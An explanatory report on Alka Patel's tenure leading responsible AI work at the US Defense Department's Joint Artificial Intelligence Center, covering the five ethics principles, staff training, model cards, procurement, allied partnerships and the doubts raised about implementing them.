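# Alka Patel's talks and interviews on responsible AI in defense

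## Who is Alka Patel, and what was she hired to do?

Alka Patel is a lawyer and executive who led the work on AI ethics at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the US Defense Department's central AI office, from early 2020 to October 2021. She was the first to hold that job. The department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the JAIC assigned Patel to put them into everyday practice, an effort it came to call Responsible AI. Before joining the JAIC, she worked as a patent attorney, counsel at a bank, and manager of a university research center in Pittsburgh.

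### The JAIC and the search for an ethicist

The Defense Department set up the JAIC in 2018 to speed up its use of AI. The office also had to guide the department on AI ethics and safety, help with cybersecurity, and build partnerships with companies, universities and allies, according to TechTarget's *Organizations hire ethicists for AI ethical concerns*. Information Age reported in 2019 that the JAIC had 60 employees and a requested budget of nearly $400 million, a year after starting with a small team and almost no money. In 2022 the department merged the JAIC into a larger office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

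On August 30, 2019, Air Force Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's director, told reporters he would hire "someone who has a deep background in ethics" to work alongside the department's lawyers. Nextgov's *The Pentagon is looking for an AI ethicist* (2019) linked the plan to protests by technology workers. The best known of these concerned Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon build software to identify objects in drone footage. More than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the project in May 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Seeks ‘Ethical Principles’ for AI Use*. Google later declined to renew the contract.

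Shanahan rejected the link, telling reporters that there had been no "backlash" and that Google's departure had nothing to do with the new post. He attributed the post to the kind of work the JAIC was taking up. On Maven, he said, ethical questions seldom came up day to day, because people still reviewed what the software detected and the project involved no weapons. The JAIC's first projects were also mostly far from combat, such as predicting when H-60 helicopters would need maintenance and helping with the response to wildfires and floods. But the largest effort planned for fiscal year 2020, which the military called "maneuver and fires," covered target development, autonomous and swarming systems, and ways to shorten the time between detecting a target and shooting at it. That work gave the JAIC an obvious reason to want ethical advice, regardless of what Google's employees thought.

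The protests probably still mattered. The Arms Control Association describes the department's effort to write ethical principles as partly an attempt to persuade AI specialists to support military programs, and Shanahan conceded at the August briefing that the department had to be clearer with the public about what it was doing. He also said that AI might reduce mistakes in combat, and perhaps civilian casualties, and that it was too early for outright bans on military uses. He treated the question of whether the department should adopt AI as settled, and wanted an ethicist to help it do so well.

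Speaking to The Christian Science Monitor (2019) that October, Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, asked what would happen if the department badly wanted a facial recognition or targeting system and the ethicist said no. Lin thought the answer depended on how much power the ethicist had, and on whether the ethicist was an employee with a job to protect or an outsider who could go back to a university.

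### How the five principles became policy

While Shanahan looked for an ethicist, the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory group that included Silicon Valley executives, was finishing the recommendations that the ethicist would have to carry out. It published them in October 2019. The work had a basis in law, because Congress had required the JAIC's director to help develop ethical and legal policies for AI in military operations. The board's supporting document, *AI Principles*, describes twelve months of consultation, with two public listening sessions, three meetings with groups of AI experts, two practical exercises with department staff, and 13 meetings of an informal working group in which partner countries took part.

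The board gave several reasons for having principles, including competition with authoritarian states over the norms for military AI and the hope of repairing the department's weakened ties with universities and technology companies. It also argued that people inside the department needed confidence in AI before they would adopt it responsibly and effectively. This argument makes ethics a condition of using the technology, a premise Patel later worked from.

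The board defined AI broadly, as a range of information-processing techniques that perform a goal-oriented task. This definition covered the rule-based expert systems that the military had used for decades as well as newer machine learning. The board distinguished AI from autonomy, since some autonomous machines contain no AI. It expected most systems that combined the two to serve in maintenance, supply, medicine or intelligence and to have nothing to do with lethal force.

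Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles on February 24, 2020. The adopted version kept the board's five headings but changed much of the wording. The official text, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, covers both combat and noncombat uses.

| Principle | What the adopted text requires, in plain words | Main change from the October 2019 draft |
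|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Department personnel must use appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. | The draft also held people responsible for "outcomes." |
| Equitable | The department must take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. | The draft's aim was to "avoid" bias, but only bias that would harm people. |
| Traceable | The personnel concerned must understand the technology and how it works, with data sources and design documents open to audit. | The draft required this understanding only of technical experts. |
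| Reliable | Each system must have explicit, well-defined uses, with testing for those uses throughout its life. | "Effectiveness" replaced "robustness" among the qualities to test. |
| Governable | The department must design systems to detect and avoid unintended consequences, with a way to shut down any that misbehave. | The draft specified shutdown by a human or by automatic means, and named "escalatory" behavior. |

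Some of these edits loosened the draft. An officer who uses a system with due care is still responsible for using it, but the adopted principle no longer mentions the results. Older rules still apply, including the law of war, and the department presented the principles as an addition to them. Replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" also set an easier test, because robustness usually means that a system keeps working under strange or hostile conditions, not just in its intended use. Other edits tightened the draft. "Should" became "will" throughout, and the traceability principle was extended from engineers to everyone whose work involves a system, which alone created a large training job.

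None of the five principles sets a number or a threshold. The first and third depend largely on the word "appropriate," and the board had warned that some principles might override others depending on the context. Someone would have to decide what the principles required for each project. DW reported that some observers suspected "a bit of an ethics-washing project," meaning ethical language with little action behind it. Whether they were right would depend on how the department put the principles into practice, and it made the JAIC the focal point for coordinating that work.

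In *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, a U.S. Department of Defense news story from the same week, Shanahan said he believed that the nation that successfully put AI principles into effect would lead in AI for many years, but he gave no evidence for this.

### A lawyer for the ethicist's job

Shanahan also announced on February 24 that he had filled the post, but he would not name the person he had chosen. Reporters at Nextgov soon confirmed that it was Patel, and Defense One's *Pentagon Taps Leader to Implement New AI Ethics* (2020) carried the story.

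Patel has a degree in materials science and engineering from the University of Pittsburgh, and a law degree and an MBA from Duquesne University, according to a speaker's biography from the Thrival Festival. She spent nine years in private practice as a patent attorney, for clients ranging from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. She then moved to the bank BNY Mellon, where she became a managing director and senior counsel and handled commercial contracts, privacy and risk management.

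From there she went to Carnegie Mellon University to help run the Risk and Regulatory Services Innovation Center, an $11 million venture sponsored by the accounting and consulting firm PwC. The center matched professors and students with businesses' problems in areas such as information security. She was deputy director when Gerson (2018) profiled her in *Patel Works To Foster Innovative Business Solutions*, and she later became executive director. The center had helped start a course for corporate chief risk officers. Patel also advised students working with a company for the first time, and told Gerson she helped them "bridge the gap between the technical side and the business side."

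Her work specifically on AI ethics was more recent. She joined the Montreal AI Ethics Institute as a research intern in July 2019, and she chaired the board of a Pittsburgh nonprofit, the Partnership to Advance Responsible Technology. The group wanted to write guidelines for responsible technology and get ordinary people talking about bias and privacy in AI, according to Technical.ly's *You don’t need to be a rocket scientist*. The article quotes the group's leaders but names Patel only as a board member. She held no Pentagon position in 2019, when Shanahan was publicly describing the job.

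Patel was not quite the ethicist Shanahan had promised in August 2019. In February 2020, MeriTalk reported, he praised her for "the right blend of technical, policy, legal, and ethics experience," listing ethics last. When Defense One asked whether she was the promised ethicist, the JAIC's spokesman, Lt. Cmdr. Arlo Abrahamson, did not say, but replied that Shanahan had always meant to hire a team of AI experts with backgrounds in ethics and policy. That is hard to reconcile with what Shanahan had said six months earlier, when he spoke of one person, though a team may well have been the better idea. Lindsey Sheppard, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Defense One that a single person with all the necessary expertise would be "a unicorn."

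Patel's start date is uncertain by a few weeks. Her LinkedIn profile listed her on the JAIC's staff from January 2020, while the Potomac Officers Club's *JAIC AI Ethics Chief Alka Patel Steps Down* puts her start after the principles were adopted in February.

Abrahamson said that Patel would help lead the JAIC's policy team and coordinate the work on the principles. She would also lead a subcommittee on the responsible use of AI, which brought together people from across the department and the armed services "to really learn what it takes to implement the principles," in Shanahan's words. The team was to produce technical safeguards, organizational controls, risk-reduction plans, training, and guidance for buying AI, and the JAIC would share all of it with the rest of the department. MeriTalk added that she would also advise on technical and policy questions beyond ethics.

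In the remarks that the two outlets printed, Abrahamson mentioned no power to stop or delay a project. That left Lin's question from the previous autumn open, and Sheppard raised a similar one with Defense One. She was pleased that the department had made ethics a priority in hiring, but said it next had to give the team real influence over what it built. She was waiting to see whether the new hires would be "effectively sidelined within the bureaucracy." She also hoped that they had a good travel budget, because they could not learn what troops need from a desk in Washington. By August 2020, the JAIC wanted to add staff to the team, according to Route Fifty's *JAIC to expand ethics team* (2020).

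"Chief ethicist" of the JAIC was a Route Fifty reporter's label for Patel. Defense One found no official title for her in February 2020. By that November she was head of AI ethics policy, and by June 2021 she was chief of responsible AI, which matched the name the JAIC was by then using for the whole program.

### Where she spoke in public

The coverage of Patel's appointment quotes Shanahan and Abrahamson but not Patel. The best sources for her own words are two recordings. One is a 46-minute podcast interview, AI Today's *Ethics, Transparency, and AI Policy at the Department of Defense (DoD)* (2020). The other is a 65-minute video of a Pentagon news conference, DVIDS's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Director Holds News Conference* (2021), where she appeared with Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, Shanahan's successor, and Jane Pinelis, the JAIC's head of test and evaluation. After leaving the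 government, she also gave a short written answer to a panel run by MIT Sloan Management Review.

Other people chose and framed the material in the remaining sources. Two are publicity from her employer, written by the JAIC's public affairs staff. *The AI Ethics Journey Will Hit New Heights in 2021* quotes her at some length, while *2021 DoD AI Symposium* (2021) summarizes a panel she led without quoting her. MilitarySpot's *DoD Incorporating AI Ethics Into Systems Engineering* (2021) and an item by ExecutiveGov are short reports on her talk at a Defense One conference. No article quoting her in Breaking Defense, another trade outlet, has been found. Jordan Smith of MeriTalk quoted her from an event held by ACT-IAC, a forum for government and the technology industry. *JAIC Announces Responsible AI Procurement Pilot; Alka Patel Quoted* (Edwards, 2021) reports on a trial of new purchasing methods.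 The Convergence's podcast episode *Bringing AI to the Joint Force* is the least useful source for establishing her views because its published summary does not separate the points made by its three speakers, all JAIC officials.

| Date | Venue or occasion | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2020 | AI Today podcast | Recording and description (AI Today) |
| January 2021 | JAIC article on the year ahead | Quotations in her employer's publicity (JAIC) |
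| January 2021 | Defense One Genius Machines summit, online | Press reports (MilitarySpot, ExecutiveGov) |
| Early 2021, exact day unknown | ACT-IAC Emerging Technology and Innovation event | Press report with quotations (Smith) |
| Undated, while head of AI ethics policy | The Convergence podcast, episode 24 | Episode and unattributed summary (The Convergence) |
| June 22, 2021 | Defense Department AI symposium, online | Her employer's summary (JAIC) |
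| June 24, 2021 | Pentagon news conference | Video recording (DVIDS) |
| July 2021 | Announcement of the procurement trial | Press report (Edwards) |
| 2022 or later | Panel on responsible AI | Her written answer (MIT Sloan Management Review) |

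## What did she say it takes to put the principles into practice?

Patel thought that putting the principles into practice depended partly on good engineering and partly on the organization around the engineers. "Many of the five principles are rooted in sound engineering practices," she told the JAIC's public affairs staff for their January 2021 article. She said the department also had to look at its structures and culture, such as how much the workforce knew about responsible AI and who would decide when somebody raised a problem.

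The article sorts the work into four "pillars": people, processes, partnerships and policy. The labels are the JAIC's, and Patel doesn't organize her quoted remarks around them, but they fit what she described elsewhere. "People" meant training, and "processes" meant the documents and checks that accompany a system from idea to use. "Partnerships" covered contractors and allied militaries, and "policy" covered committees and written guidance. The JAIC reported that it had started on all four in 2020, mostly with pilots, drafts and meetings.

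The published description of Patel's AI Today interview that November includes none of her remarks, so it doesn't help answer this question. Its statement that the department takes ethics "very seriously" is the podcast's own.

### Training people who do not build AI

In a September 2020 interview for FedScoop's *How the DOD is developing its AI ethics guidance*, Patel said she wanted to make "ethics a natural part of the way we all think." She did not want staff to assume that ethics was only the technologists' responsibility. "Frankly, it is all part of our jobs," she said.

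Sharing responsibility widely makes sense in a department that buys much of its technology. A contracting officer decides what to ask a vendor for, and a budget planner decides whether there is money for testing. An engineer who later finds a problem in the data may be limited by choices that other people made a year before. But when everyone shares a duty, no one in particular may take it on, so someone also needs the authority to act on a concern.

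Patel tried to spread the duty of applying the principles among JAIC staff through the Responsible AI Champions pilot. She recruited 15 staff, and told MeriTalk that they came from areas such as human resources, acquisition, planning and budgeting, and the JAIC's mission teams. Over nine weeks, specialists from several fields taught an initial training and then weekly sessions of instruction, small-group discussion and case studies. Patel said she had wanted "an experiential learning process for the cohort rather than a lecture series." Participants had to work out what each principle meant for their own job.

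Afterwards they were to return to their teams, teach their colleagues, and act as the JAIC's "eyes and ears on the ground," passing concerns upward. FedScoop's *JAIC launches pilot for implementing new DOD AI ethics principles* compared the model to one Microsoft had piloted for its own AI governance. The plan did not specify who would receive the concerns or what that person could do about them. Nine months later, in the January 2021 article, Patel still listed "governance structures for escalation and decisioning" among the things the department had to look at.

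The JAIC announced the end of the course in July 2020 and claimed "proven initial success," but the only support it gave was "very positive feedback from the cohort members." It published no before-and-after test of what participants knew, and no example of a project that changed because a Champion had spoken up. The closest evidence of a result comes from Pinelis, the head of testing, who took the course and told FedScoop that her staff had tried to build ethics "into every piece of the test and evaluation process." But that was already her job, and she did not credit the course for the change.

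Patel still meant to expand the program. She called the JAIC "a wonderful testbed" and said she was in talks with the armed services and other parts of the department. By January 2021, the plan was to run a pilot in the wider department that spring. The JAIC had also included AI ethics in the department's workforce education strategy and taught it in an October 2020 trial course for people who buy AI or manage its development. Shanahan, by then retiring, expected training the department on AI to take five to ten years.

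### The model card and Project Salus

Patel told an audience at George Washington University in April 2021 that her team considered ethics from "the very beginning when the problem is being framed," rather than adding it at the end of a project (Brown, 2021, *How Responsible Artificial Intelligence Is Shaping the Future*). She said that at that stage the team considered who had a stake in the system, what harm it might do, and what the developers would need to test. Her example was a prototype that predicted where people would start panic-buying groceries early in the pandemic.

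Brown does not name the tool, but it was Project Salus. Government Executive's *The Pentagon Will Use AI to Predict Panic Buying, COVID-19 Hotspots* (2020) describes a JAIC prototype of that name that did the same thing, down to the zip code and sometimes the individual store. Salus matters for Patel's record because the JAIC also chose it as the test case for a model card, the center's first reported piece of ethics paperwork.

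Salus forecast shortages by combining data from many sources. Some of the data was public, such as census figures. The most important data for food came from retailers and data brokers, and showed which products were leaving the shelves and when. The software fed its forecasts into the mapping systems of the National Guard and of Northern Command, the military headquarters for North America, which were supporting the federal pandemic response. The JAIC called the result a dashboard for spotting where critical supplies might run short. Nand Mulchandani, then the JAIC's chief technology officer, said that Salus complied with privacy law because his team was looking at buying trends, not individuals' purchases.

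A model card is a short standard document about a trained model. According to NVIDIA's *Enhancing AI Transparency and Ethical Considerations with Model Card++*, the idea comes from a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and other researchers, who wanted a common way to document models. Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024) write in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* that a card typically describes the model's intended uses and the data that went into it. Cards usually also include measures of performance.

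The JAIC said its card was for "traceability and documentation" but did not describe what it contained. If the card followed the usual pattern, it could have helped with some of the five principles much more than others.

| Principle | What a model card could contribute for Salus | What it would leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A list of the retail and census data behind the forecasts, and an account of how developers built the model | Making sure that the people who use the forecasts understand them |
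| Reliable | A statement of the uses for which developers tested the model, with the results | The testing itself, and repeat tests as shopping habits change |
| Equitable | Figures showing whether forecasts were worse for some neighborhoods, if anyone measured this | Correcting the difference |
| Responsible | Information that helps an officer decide how far to trust a forecast | The officer's judgment, and responsibility for acting on it |
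| Governable | A note of known failures | Detecting a failure during use and shutting the system down |

This closely fits the traceability principle, which asks for auditable data sources and design documents. Reliability is harder to satisfy because the adopted text requires "explicit, well-defined uses," while Mulchandani presented Salus as a tool that could predict many different problems depending on the data. He hoped it would become the supply and logistics platform for all the armed services, saying, "You just plug in different datasets." The JAIC also confirmed that Salus was a prototype for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the military's effort to link its weapons, vehicles and personnel in one network. A card written about grocery shortages in 2020 would be little help to someone using a model retrained for ammunition.

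Someone therefore has to rewrite the card whenever the model or its use changes. In its draft guidance on AI documentation, NIST, the US standards agency, lists a trade-off between making documents informative and keeping them up to date. The JAIC sensibly planned to make the card part of every project's existing workflow so that updating it would be routine, but in January 2021 this was still a goal.

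The card also comes too late for the work Patel described at George Washington University. Developers write it after training a model, and by then they have already decided what problem to solve and whose data to use. Two other tools, a harms analysis and a risk assessment, were meant for use throughout a project, including the start, but the JAIC was still developing both in January 2021. It was also looking for ways to build them, with checkpoints, into the Joint Common Foundation, its shared platform for developing AI. Patel's team may well have discussed possible harms without a finished tool, but neither she nor the JAIC mentioned a decision about Salus that came out differently as a result.

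Patel told FedScoop that software might show that a model was biased or a poor match for the problem, but people would still make the ethical decision about whether to go ahead. The term "human operators" comes from FedScoop's paraphrase, so it is unclear whether a tester or program manager could refuse to field a system that a commander wanted.

### Contractors and allies

Companies supplied much of the data for Salus and would build many of the department's other systems, so the JAIC began putting the principles into contracts before it had guidance for its own staff. By April 2020 it had included them in a warfighting project's statement of work, the part of a request for bids that describes what the contractor must do. In May it and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, awarded the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year order worth $800 million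 for AI to support warfighting. According to MeriTalk, Mulchandani told an audience that month that this would have been one of the department's first attempts to build the principles into a request for bids. He also said there had been a "huge internal debate" about how to turn them into code.

The effect of the contract language is hard to judge because the JAIC did not release the request for bids and declined to tell FedScoop what guidance it was giving contractors. Its spokesman said only that the policy team would advise throughout the purchase and development on what it expected from vendors. In Federal News Network's *Challenges of DoD's Ethical Principles for AI*, Paul Lewis, an ethics director at the defense contractor BAE Systems, broadly praised the department's work. But he wanted it to clarify "appropriate" and "unintended bias," which a contractor would need to understand before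 promising to comply.

Military buyers usually use "interoperability" to mean that one organization's equipment works with another's. At the ACT-IAC event in 2021, Patel argued that the word should also cover culture, processes and principles, because a company selling AI to the department may have its own ethical code and way of working, MeriTalk reported. A vendor's software might connect perfectly to a military network, but if the vendor treats its training data as a trade secret, the department cannot audit that data as its traceability principle requires.

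Patel presented this as an open problem. She asked how the two sides could align to build trust, called it "such a complex conversation," and said the department could not solve it alone. The JAIC had meanwhile been revising its requests for bids and had held a workshop on ethics in procurement with the World Economic Forum.

She had already applied the same idea to allies. On September 15 and 16, 2020, the JAIC hosted the first meeting of the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum for 13 nations including the United States. Most were NATO members or long-standing partners such as Japan and Australia. They discussed ethical principles and how to carry them out. Patel told Harper in *U.S. Military Wants to Bring Allies into AI Fold* that some had written their own principles and others were still drafting them. She said they agreed that democratic values should be at the heart of military AI.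 She then asked whether they could also agree on, "for example, specific tools or processes."

The forum grew to 16 nations in May 2021, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD host international AI Defence partnership forum*. Three years later, the JAIC's successor, the CDAO, was still convening 16 members, for a meeting on acquisition and partnerships (CDAO, 2024). Both sources describe the forum as a place to share best practices, which is useful but falls short of the common tools Patel had asked about.

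Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told Harper that the US military was "far ahead of other countries in thinking through these challenges." In a commentary that October, CNAS (2020) argued that the JAIC would need more authority and resources for the principles to be "meaningful and enduring."

### Understanding before policy

The JAIC had little power to compel the rest of the department, but it did have a subcommittee on responsible AI, which Patel's team launched in March 2020. About 50 people from all the department's major components met monthly to work on policy and governance. The JAIC did not name any decision or document that the group had produced by the end of the year.

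Patel defended a slow start. "Understanding has to occur across the Department before we can put out policy," she said in January 2021, if the policy was to be "meaningful and impactful." She wanted a strategy and guide that the department could revise as it learned, and that provided central direction while leaving the armed services enough freedom to work out their own practices. She called ethics "a journey, not a destination," and expected mistakes.

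This order has merit because the principles depend on judgment, and officials who do not understand them will probably reduce them to a form to fill in. The drawback is that there is no clear point at which officials understand enough, and an uninterested office can wait until a policy exists. In September 2020, the JAIC expected to give employees across the department a detailed guide within six months. The guidance was still not final when Patel left thirteen months later, according to FedScoop's *DOD’s AI ethics lead Alka Patel departs*.

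Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks set deadlines in a memo of May 26, 2021, published by the Department of Defense (2021). She reaffirmed the five principles for AI "of any scale." She also created a Responsible AI Working Council, with members at the level of colonel or the civilian equivalent from the armed services and from offices including the general counsel, the inspector general and operational testing.

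| Task in the Hicks memo | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Name the council's members | 14 days, or June 9, 2021 |
| Train them, using a course based on the Champions pilot | 30 days after their selection |
| Draft a strategy and implementation plan | 90 days, or August 24 |
| Recommend changes to how the department buys AI | 120 days, or September 23 |
| Present a plan for developing expert staff | October 1 |
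| Finish the strategy and implementation plan | 150 days, or October 23 |

The schedule kept Patel's order but shortened it to five months, with the council members taking the training before they drafted the strategy. Hicks's use of the Champions course is also the best evidence that the pilot had some influence. It shows that the department's leaders thought the course was worth repeating, but not that it changed how anyone built or bought AI.

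Hicks set out six "foundational tenets" for the work. Four of them correspond roughly to the JAIC's pillars: governance, the workforce, the life cycle of AI products, and ties with industry and allies. A fifth was to earn the trust of the troops who would use AI, through training, testing and monitoring.

The remaining tenet, "requirements validation," may have been the most consequential. Before the military buys a major system, senior officers approve a formal statement of what the system must do. Hicks wanted responsible AI written into those statements so that it would bind a program from the start, without relying on a Champion to persuade people. The Department of Defense's news summary of the memo, *Memo Outlines DOD Plans for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, left this tenet out.

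Hicks made the JAIC's director responsible for coordinating the work, assessing it and reporting on it. Patel's office now had deadlines and a senior official's backing, but Hicks still did not give the JAIC or the council power to halt a project, the kind of veto Patrick Lin had asked about in 2019.

In July 2021, about two months before the council's recommendations on buying AI were due, the JAIC announced the responsible AI procurement pilot that Edwards reported. The pilot followed more than a year of work on contract language. Patel had said at the ACT-IAC event that the department needed to fit its principles and processes to those of the companies it bought from, and the pilot addressed that problem.

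## Did she show that ethics helps military AI adoption, and how did she answer doubts?

Patel did not show that ethics helps the military adopt AI, and she claimed less than that in the remarks reporters quoted. When she talked about speed, she mostly denied that ethics slows work down. She told FedScoop in September 2020 that ethics is "not meant to be an obstacle or slow things down." That describes the JAIC's intent, but a review can still delay a project for weeks even if nobody means it to.

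FedScoop added, apparently paraphrasing Patel, that ethics might look like an obstacle if rival countries put fewer limits on their own military AI. She also named a worldwide escalation of autonomy in lethal weapons as a top concern. That concern gave her reason to want some systems to arrive slowly, so she was not simply an advocate of speed.

Four months later, in Nextgov's *How the Pentagon’s AI Center Aims to Advance ‘Responsible AI Literacy’* (2021), she described the aim of her training as "muscle memory." This suggests how ethics might avoid slowing people down, since an engineer who checks data out of habit does not have to wait for the policy team to ask. Patel did not spell this out, and she was discussing how well staff knew the principles, not how soon the department would field AI.

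### The Defense One talk and two other appearances

Patel spoke at Defense One's online Genius Machines summit on January 21, 2021. MilitarySpot's account, reprinted from the Defense Department's own news service, paraphrases her throughout. According to that account, she said officials wanted ethics built into the design and use of AI because AI lets systems decide and act so quickly, so she was citing speed as a reason for ethics rather than a benefit she expected from it.

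Her point about contractors bears more directly on adoption. She said companies and their employees need assurance that the department will use what they build ethically, and in return they have to build it to ethical standards. She wanted a similar understanding with allies about how ethics affects their forces' ability to work together.

Broadband Breakfast's *Many Questions Remain Unanswered About Big Tech, Defense Use of AI* (2021) covers the same event and also paraphrases Patel. She called for a governance structure and standard tools for assessing risk, whatever the AI was used for, and said the public and private sectors had to collaborate for agencies to get better products. The reporter wrote that Patel believed using AI tools would become second nature once the basic guidelines existed.

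In the reports, that is the closest she comes to saying that ethics speeds adoption, but it is weak evidence. "Second nature" sounds a lot like "muscle memory," her phrase that same month for the habit of applying the principles, so the reporter may have turned a remark about ethics tools into one about AI tools.

Patel also appeared on the Army podcast The Convergence on December 3, 2020, with Pinelis and Jacqueline Tame, the JAIC's acting deputy director. According to the show notes, which don't identify who made each point, outdated processes and cultural barriers hindered even the simplest use of AI, automating repetitive work. Battlefield use would also require better data, modern computer systems, skilled recruits, suitable policies and more willingness to accept risk. The panel also asked how to ensure that "moral agents" use the tools. That question is close to Patel's job, but any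 of the three could have raised it. If the list is right, policy was one of many obstacles, and good principles would do little to help a unit with unusable data adopt AI.

Written coverage of the Pentagon briefing on June 24, 2021, adds nothing to Patel's case. DVIDS posted the video without a transcript, and Defense Daily's report quotes only Groen, the JAIC's director.

### The case for ethics as an aid to adoption

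Patel doesn't make the whole argument in any one of the reports, so it has to be pieced together from her remarks and those of other officials. A company or an allied military that knows which principles the department follows has more reason to trust it and is readier to work with it. The department then gets better technology and can use it alongside its allies. Developers also spend less on checks that are part of their ordinary work than on checks added at the end. The department can therefore use AI sooner or in more places.

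| Step | Who made the claim | What would have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared principles win trust | Patel, about contractors, their employees and allies | Companies or engineers that had refused military work and then accepted it |
| Trust widens cooperation | Patel in part; Hicks, about foreign partnerships | More bidders for contracts, or more software and data shared with allies |
| Built-in checks cost less than late ones | Patel asked for early checks; the JAIC said built-in tools would be easier to adopt | Time and money that similar projects spent on reviews and repairs |
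| The department adopts AI faster | Hicks came closest; Patel only in a doubtful paraphrase | Time from prototype to regular use, with and without the checks |

The press reports of Patel's talks contain no figures of this kind, and neither does the JAIC's January 2021 article.

Patel's best direct statement on trust came at the ACT-IAC event, where she called for closer alignment with suppliers "so that we engender … trust," as quoted in MeriTalk's *JAIC's Ethical AI Lead Marks Progress on Operationalizing Principles*. She was describing a goal and did not report that it had been met.

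Hicks made bolder claims. In her May 2021 memo, she described a trusted ecosystem as a way to enhance the department's capabilities as well as build confidence, according to Defense One (2021). *Pentagon No. 2 reaffirms artificial intelligence principles* (Doubleday, 2021) quotes her as writing that leadership in military ethics and AI safety would "strengthen partnerships around the world." At the department's AI symposium that June, she called responsible AI "the foundation for that trust," meaning the trust that military operators and commanders need before they will rely on a system, according to the Department of Defense's *Deputy Defense Secretary Announces New Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2021). This is probably the strongest version of the argument, because a commander can leave an untrusted tool switched off. But Hicks was Patel's superior, and it is only a reasonable guess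 that Patel agreed with her.

In its January 2021 article, the JAIC said that building new tools, such as the model card and the harms analysis, into existing workflows would lower the barrier to adopting them and "accelerate scaling of Responsible AI." That claim is about how quickly ethics tools spread, which is different from how quickly the military adopts AI. Even if every project in the department had a model card, the projects could reach the troops no sooner, and writing the cards could delay them slightly.

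Patel argued for starting early when she spoke at George Washington University, but another panelist, Rajeev Ronanki of the health insurer Anthem, was the one who described the consequences of delay. Brown reported him as saying that when companies automate using poor data, there is "a huge amount of work to go back" and fix it.

His point also applies to military projects. If a team building software to predict helicopter maintenance learns at the start that the software must work on the oldest aircraft, it can collect their records along with the rest. If the team learns this during final testing, it has to find the records, retrain the model and test it again. But every project has to spend money on the early check, including those that would never have run into trouble. Whether the department saves money overall depends on how often the checks catch a problem that would have been expensive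 to fix later.

Megan Lamberth, a researcher at the think tank CNAS, supported part of the argument. She told Nextgov that no one should see the JAIC's emphasis on ethics and reliability as a constraint, because it gave the department a chance to lead its allies in setting standards. She also expected the JAIC to have trouble balancing speed and scale against safety, and predicted "institutional and bureaucratic resistance" to AI, some of it from people who knew little about the technology.

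That last remark suggests a simpler way Patel's work could have helped. Her courses also taught staff outside engineering about AI itself, and officials who understand a system may be less inclined to block it out of unfamiliarity, whatever they think of the five principles. If so, the benefit would come mainly from teaching people about AI, and an ordinary technical course might do nearly as well.

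### Project Maven and the reluctant engineer

No public reply by Patel to a named critic was found, but her remarks on other occasions are relevant to the main doubts, including the one technology workers raised before she was hired.

Patel in effect answered people like the Google employees who had protested against Project Maven with the assurance she described at the Defense One summit. She was right to mention employees as well as companies, because Google's employees had objected to work that their managers had accepted.

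The five principles' requirements for testing and shutdown might satisfy an engineer who fears careless use, but not someone who objects to helping a drone find targets at all, because the principles don't rule out any military purpose. For that person, a well-tested and fully documented targeting system may be worse than a poor one, because the military will use it more.

Freedberg wrote in Breaking Defense that writing regulations would take months, but convincing industry and academia to trust the military with AI could take years. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021) named Anduril and Palantir as firms for which military contracts had become important business, so they needed little convincing. The principles' assurance therefore mattered most for companies with other customers and uneasy staff, such as Google. In the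 reports of her talks, Patel named no company or engineer that the principles had persuaded.

### Guidance that outsiders could not see

In spring 2020, about two months after the department adopted the principles, FedScoop wrote that their implementation had been "less visible" than the principles. The JAIC had published no guidance on how to apply them. The complaint was perhaps a little unfair so soon, but it still held the following January, when Patel told Nextgov it "would be premature for us to discuss details" of the policy her team was working on. She also declined to say whether the team would grow.

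She answered that the department had to learn before it could write rules. "We don't have all the answers, but we are going to try things," she said in the JAIC's article that month. She told companies and academics at the ACT-IAC event that there was "still a lot to learn." This candor was sensible for the head of a new program, and more convincing than a claim that the JAIC had solved the problem.

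Guidance that the JAIC has not released does weaken the argument from trust, though, because it cannot give contractors much assurance about how the military will use their software. Patel could reasonably ask for patience, but she could not also expect outsiders to trust the department based on work they could not inspect.

Outside scrutiny would have been a better answer, and Patel welcomed some. Speaking to Nextgov, she pointed to two sections of the defense authorization act that Congress had passed on January 1, 2021. Section 233 required the defense secretary to set up a board of advisers for the JAIC, whose duties would include evaluating ethical matters. Section 235 called for an assessment of whether the department was able to buy ethically developed AI. That July the JAIC also brought an outside organization, the Responsible AI Institute, into its procurement pilot, as *Joint Artificial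 Intelligence Center to Pilot a Responsible AI Procurement Process* (Lefaivre Škopac, 2021) announced. These arrangements gave people outside the JAIC a reason to ask for its guidance, though they did not require the JAIC to publish it.

### Testing as a gate

Pinelis, Patel's colleague, raised the hardest doubt. She said at a government technology event in August 2020 that ethical requirements are "very qualitative" and that her testers had to turn them into something "very objective, very quantifiable for each product," according to Route Fifty.

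Some principles are easier to test than others. A tester can measure whether a system shuts down on command and how long that takes. To test for bias, a tester can compare error rates between groups, but someone must first choose the groups and decide how large a difference is acceptable. "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" has no obvious measurement, since the phrase describes the person using the system.

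Pinelis described a process for the parts that her staff could test. Developers would collect ethical requirements at the start, along with user and security requirements, and revisit them throughout development. She called this "devsecethops," a play on the software industry's name for building security into development. The JAIC had bought several test harnesses, programs that run a model through a set of trials and report how it did. A vendor could submit a model, see the results and quickly try again. Testers would move on to trials with other equipment and with the people who would use the algorithm only when it was good enough.

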